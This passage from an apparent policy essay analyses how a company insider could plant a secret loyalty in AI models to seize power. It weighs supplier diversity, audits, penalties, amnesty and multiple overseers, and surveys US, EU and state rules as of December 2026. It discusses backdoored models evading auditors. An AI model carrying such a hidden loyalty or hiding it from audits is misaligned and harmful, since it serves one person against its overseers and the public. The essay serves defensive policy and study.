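
A hidden loyalty in one company's AI models is less useful for seizing power if other companies' models can oppose it. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI systems from several developers. It also recommends a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

If such measures reduce a plotter's chance of success in a favourable opening from 80 to 60 per cent, the value of preparing falls from 3.7 to −0.1. But if the other suppliers' systems cannot act during a constitutional crisis, a plotter might still need to control only a small share of the country's military AI.

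If one company pulls far ahead, Forethought recommends that it share different capabilities with different groups. The company should give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems. It should share the ability to do AI research with employees and auditors, so that nobody can give a model a loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect. It should not share military abilities widely, and several government bodies should oversee them. Such sharing conflicts with proposals to keep the strongest models inside a company for safety reasons. A compromise is to withhold a model from the public but let auditors and other outside bodies use it under supervision.

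### What the rules covered in December 2026

The United States relied mainly on a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone involved (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

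The companies later agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord covers unreleased models, because the controls apply during training as well as deployment. It could also cover executives, since the auditors report to independent directors. However, the risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor who checks only the controls against those risks has no particular reason to look for a secret loyalty or read the chief executive's logs.

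In October the leaders of the White House's AI task force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of problems, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force plans a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. An executive responsible for a problem might be able to stop the company from reporting it.

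Congress had three bills to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use. It would also let officials require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which could preserve the human witnesses that a plotter would like to do without.
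- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. An insider could use a model for a long time before that point.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not by itself force a company to meet one for either its executives' access or its unreleased models.

SAFE comes closest to addressing covert preparation, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. An insider could use that time to prepare, unless evaluators can examine old models and records when they arrive.

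Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is doubtful how far these powers cover unreleased models, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes some models that companies use only internally. The fines also fall on the company, so a person planning a seizure might lose very little.

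California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, including by insiders. But a chief executive may be the one who authorises modifications, in which case changes they order would not be unauthorised. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage to property, so a quiet seizure of power might not count as one.

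The law also protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report certain dangers to state or federal authorities, or to the right people within the company. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, although other employment law may offer some protection. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

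### Penalties that leave a reason to stop

Raising the penalty for exposure seems simpler than building better logs. Gary Becker showed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a government can spend less on policing if it gives heavier punishments to the few offenders it catches. In the option formula, a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 has the same expected penalty as a 5 per cent chance of losing 40.

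Once an insider has prepared and is about to be found out, a harsher penalty for exposure can encourage an attempt. Suppose that conditions are unfavourable, so an attempt has about a 2 per cent chance of success and an expected value of −95.6. If the penalty is 40, the insider does better to stop and accept it, but if it is 100, they do slightly better to make the attempt, although it will almost certainly fail and may kill people.

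George Stigler described the general problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). A thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars has no reason not to steal five thousand. Such a penalty lacks what Stigler called marginal deterrence, the extra punishment that discourages someone from committing a greater crime instead of a lesser one.

An insider facing certain exposure prefers to attempt a seizure if its chance of success is above

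(L − D) / (V + L).

The table uses V = L = 100 and a 5 per cent chance of exposure:

| Penalty for exposure D | Value of preparing | Chance of success above which a cornered insider attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 45% |
| 40 | 3.7 | 30% |
| 80 | 1.7 | 10% |
| 94 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0% |

A penalty of 94 is enough to make preparing no better than waiting, but it leaves anyone who prepares anyway with very little reason to stop. If the chance of exposure is raised to 11 per cent, a penalty of 40 deters preparation equally well, and a cornered insider then stops unless an attempt has at least a 30 per cent chance of success. Better detection is therefore safer than heavier punishment, provided the company acts before the insider can respond.

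Governments could instead raise L, the loss from a failed attempt, but the punishment for a failed coup is already close to the maximum in many countries. The remaining option is to match the penalties for preparation to its seriousness. An insider who kept unapproved access could lose that access, someone who concealed it could lose their job, and someone who planted a hidden loyalty in an AI system could face several years in prison, which is still much less than the sentence for an attempt.

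The legal penalty for planting a secret loyalty in an AI model may be too low. *AI Integrity* notes that American law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably charge other insiders under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but nobody has tested whether it covers employees who use authorised access to subvert a model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. A chief executive with permission to change a model could make a similar argument. Creating a specific offence of secretly altering a model to serve an undisclosed person would remove this doubt.

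### Amnesty for early disclosure

A government or company could also offer a light penalty to anyone who discloses a hidden loyalty before investigators find it. Disclosure would remove both the danger and the person's reason to make a desperate attempt to seize power.

Whether an insider accepts depends on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose that a new audit has a chance a of finding the loyalty, that being caught costs 40, and that confessing first costs 5. An insider who stays silent keeps an option worth 6 if the audit fails, so silence is worth

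6(1 − a) − 40a = 6 − 46a.

This falls below −5 when a exceeds about 24 per cent. An amnesty would therefore achieve little without a credible audit. The automated auditors in *AuditBench* identified hidden behaviours at rates both above and below that figure.

A permanent amnesty would make it less risky to start preparing, as would leniency towards plotters who stop. Limiting the amnesty to steps taken before its announcement avoids most of this problem, as long as nobody expects another amnesty.

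Amnesty might work better for accomplices, judging by its record in competition law. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first, but an insider working alone with an AI system does not. The employees who unknowingly helped the chief executive in the 2025 scenario might have come forward if they had been sure that nobody would blame them.

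### Power in the hands of overseers

Oversight gives power to the people who carry it out. A Commerce Secretary who can block a model's release could use that power to demand favours from a company, and a president could appoint a secretary willing to do so. The director of national intelligence chairs the White House's AI task force, and a defence official is to build its reporting system, so much of what the government learns about unreleased models might reach only the executive branch. An executive at an AI company who feared that officials would misuse AI might also see this as a reason to act first.

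Forethought opposes merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, because no comparable project could check its work. Some security measures inside companies have a similar drawback. *AI Integrity* recommends dividing knowledge of the systems that filter training data among several teams, but warns that this concentrates power among the few people who know how the whole process works.

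Forethought proposes having several overseers, including courts, legislators from all major parties and perhaps allied governments. Suppose each overseer has an independent one-in-ten chance of being corrupt. A single overseer would fail to raise the alarm one time in ten, while three would all fail only one time in a thousand. But the chance that at least one of the three is corrupt rises to 27 per cent. Adding overseers is therefore safer if each can inspect records and raise an alarm, but none can use the unrestricted models alone.

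Company leaders may also have a selfish reason to accept such controls. In the base example, an insider who accepts them gives up an option worth at most 3.7. If the insider thinks a rival's seizure of power would be as bad as their own failed coup, a rule that cuts the chance of the rival succeeding from 30 to 10 per cent would be worth 20 to them. The rule must also bind the rival to have this benefit, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary accord whenever its leader chooses.
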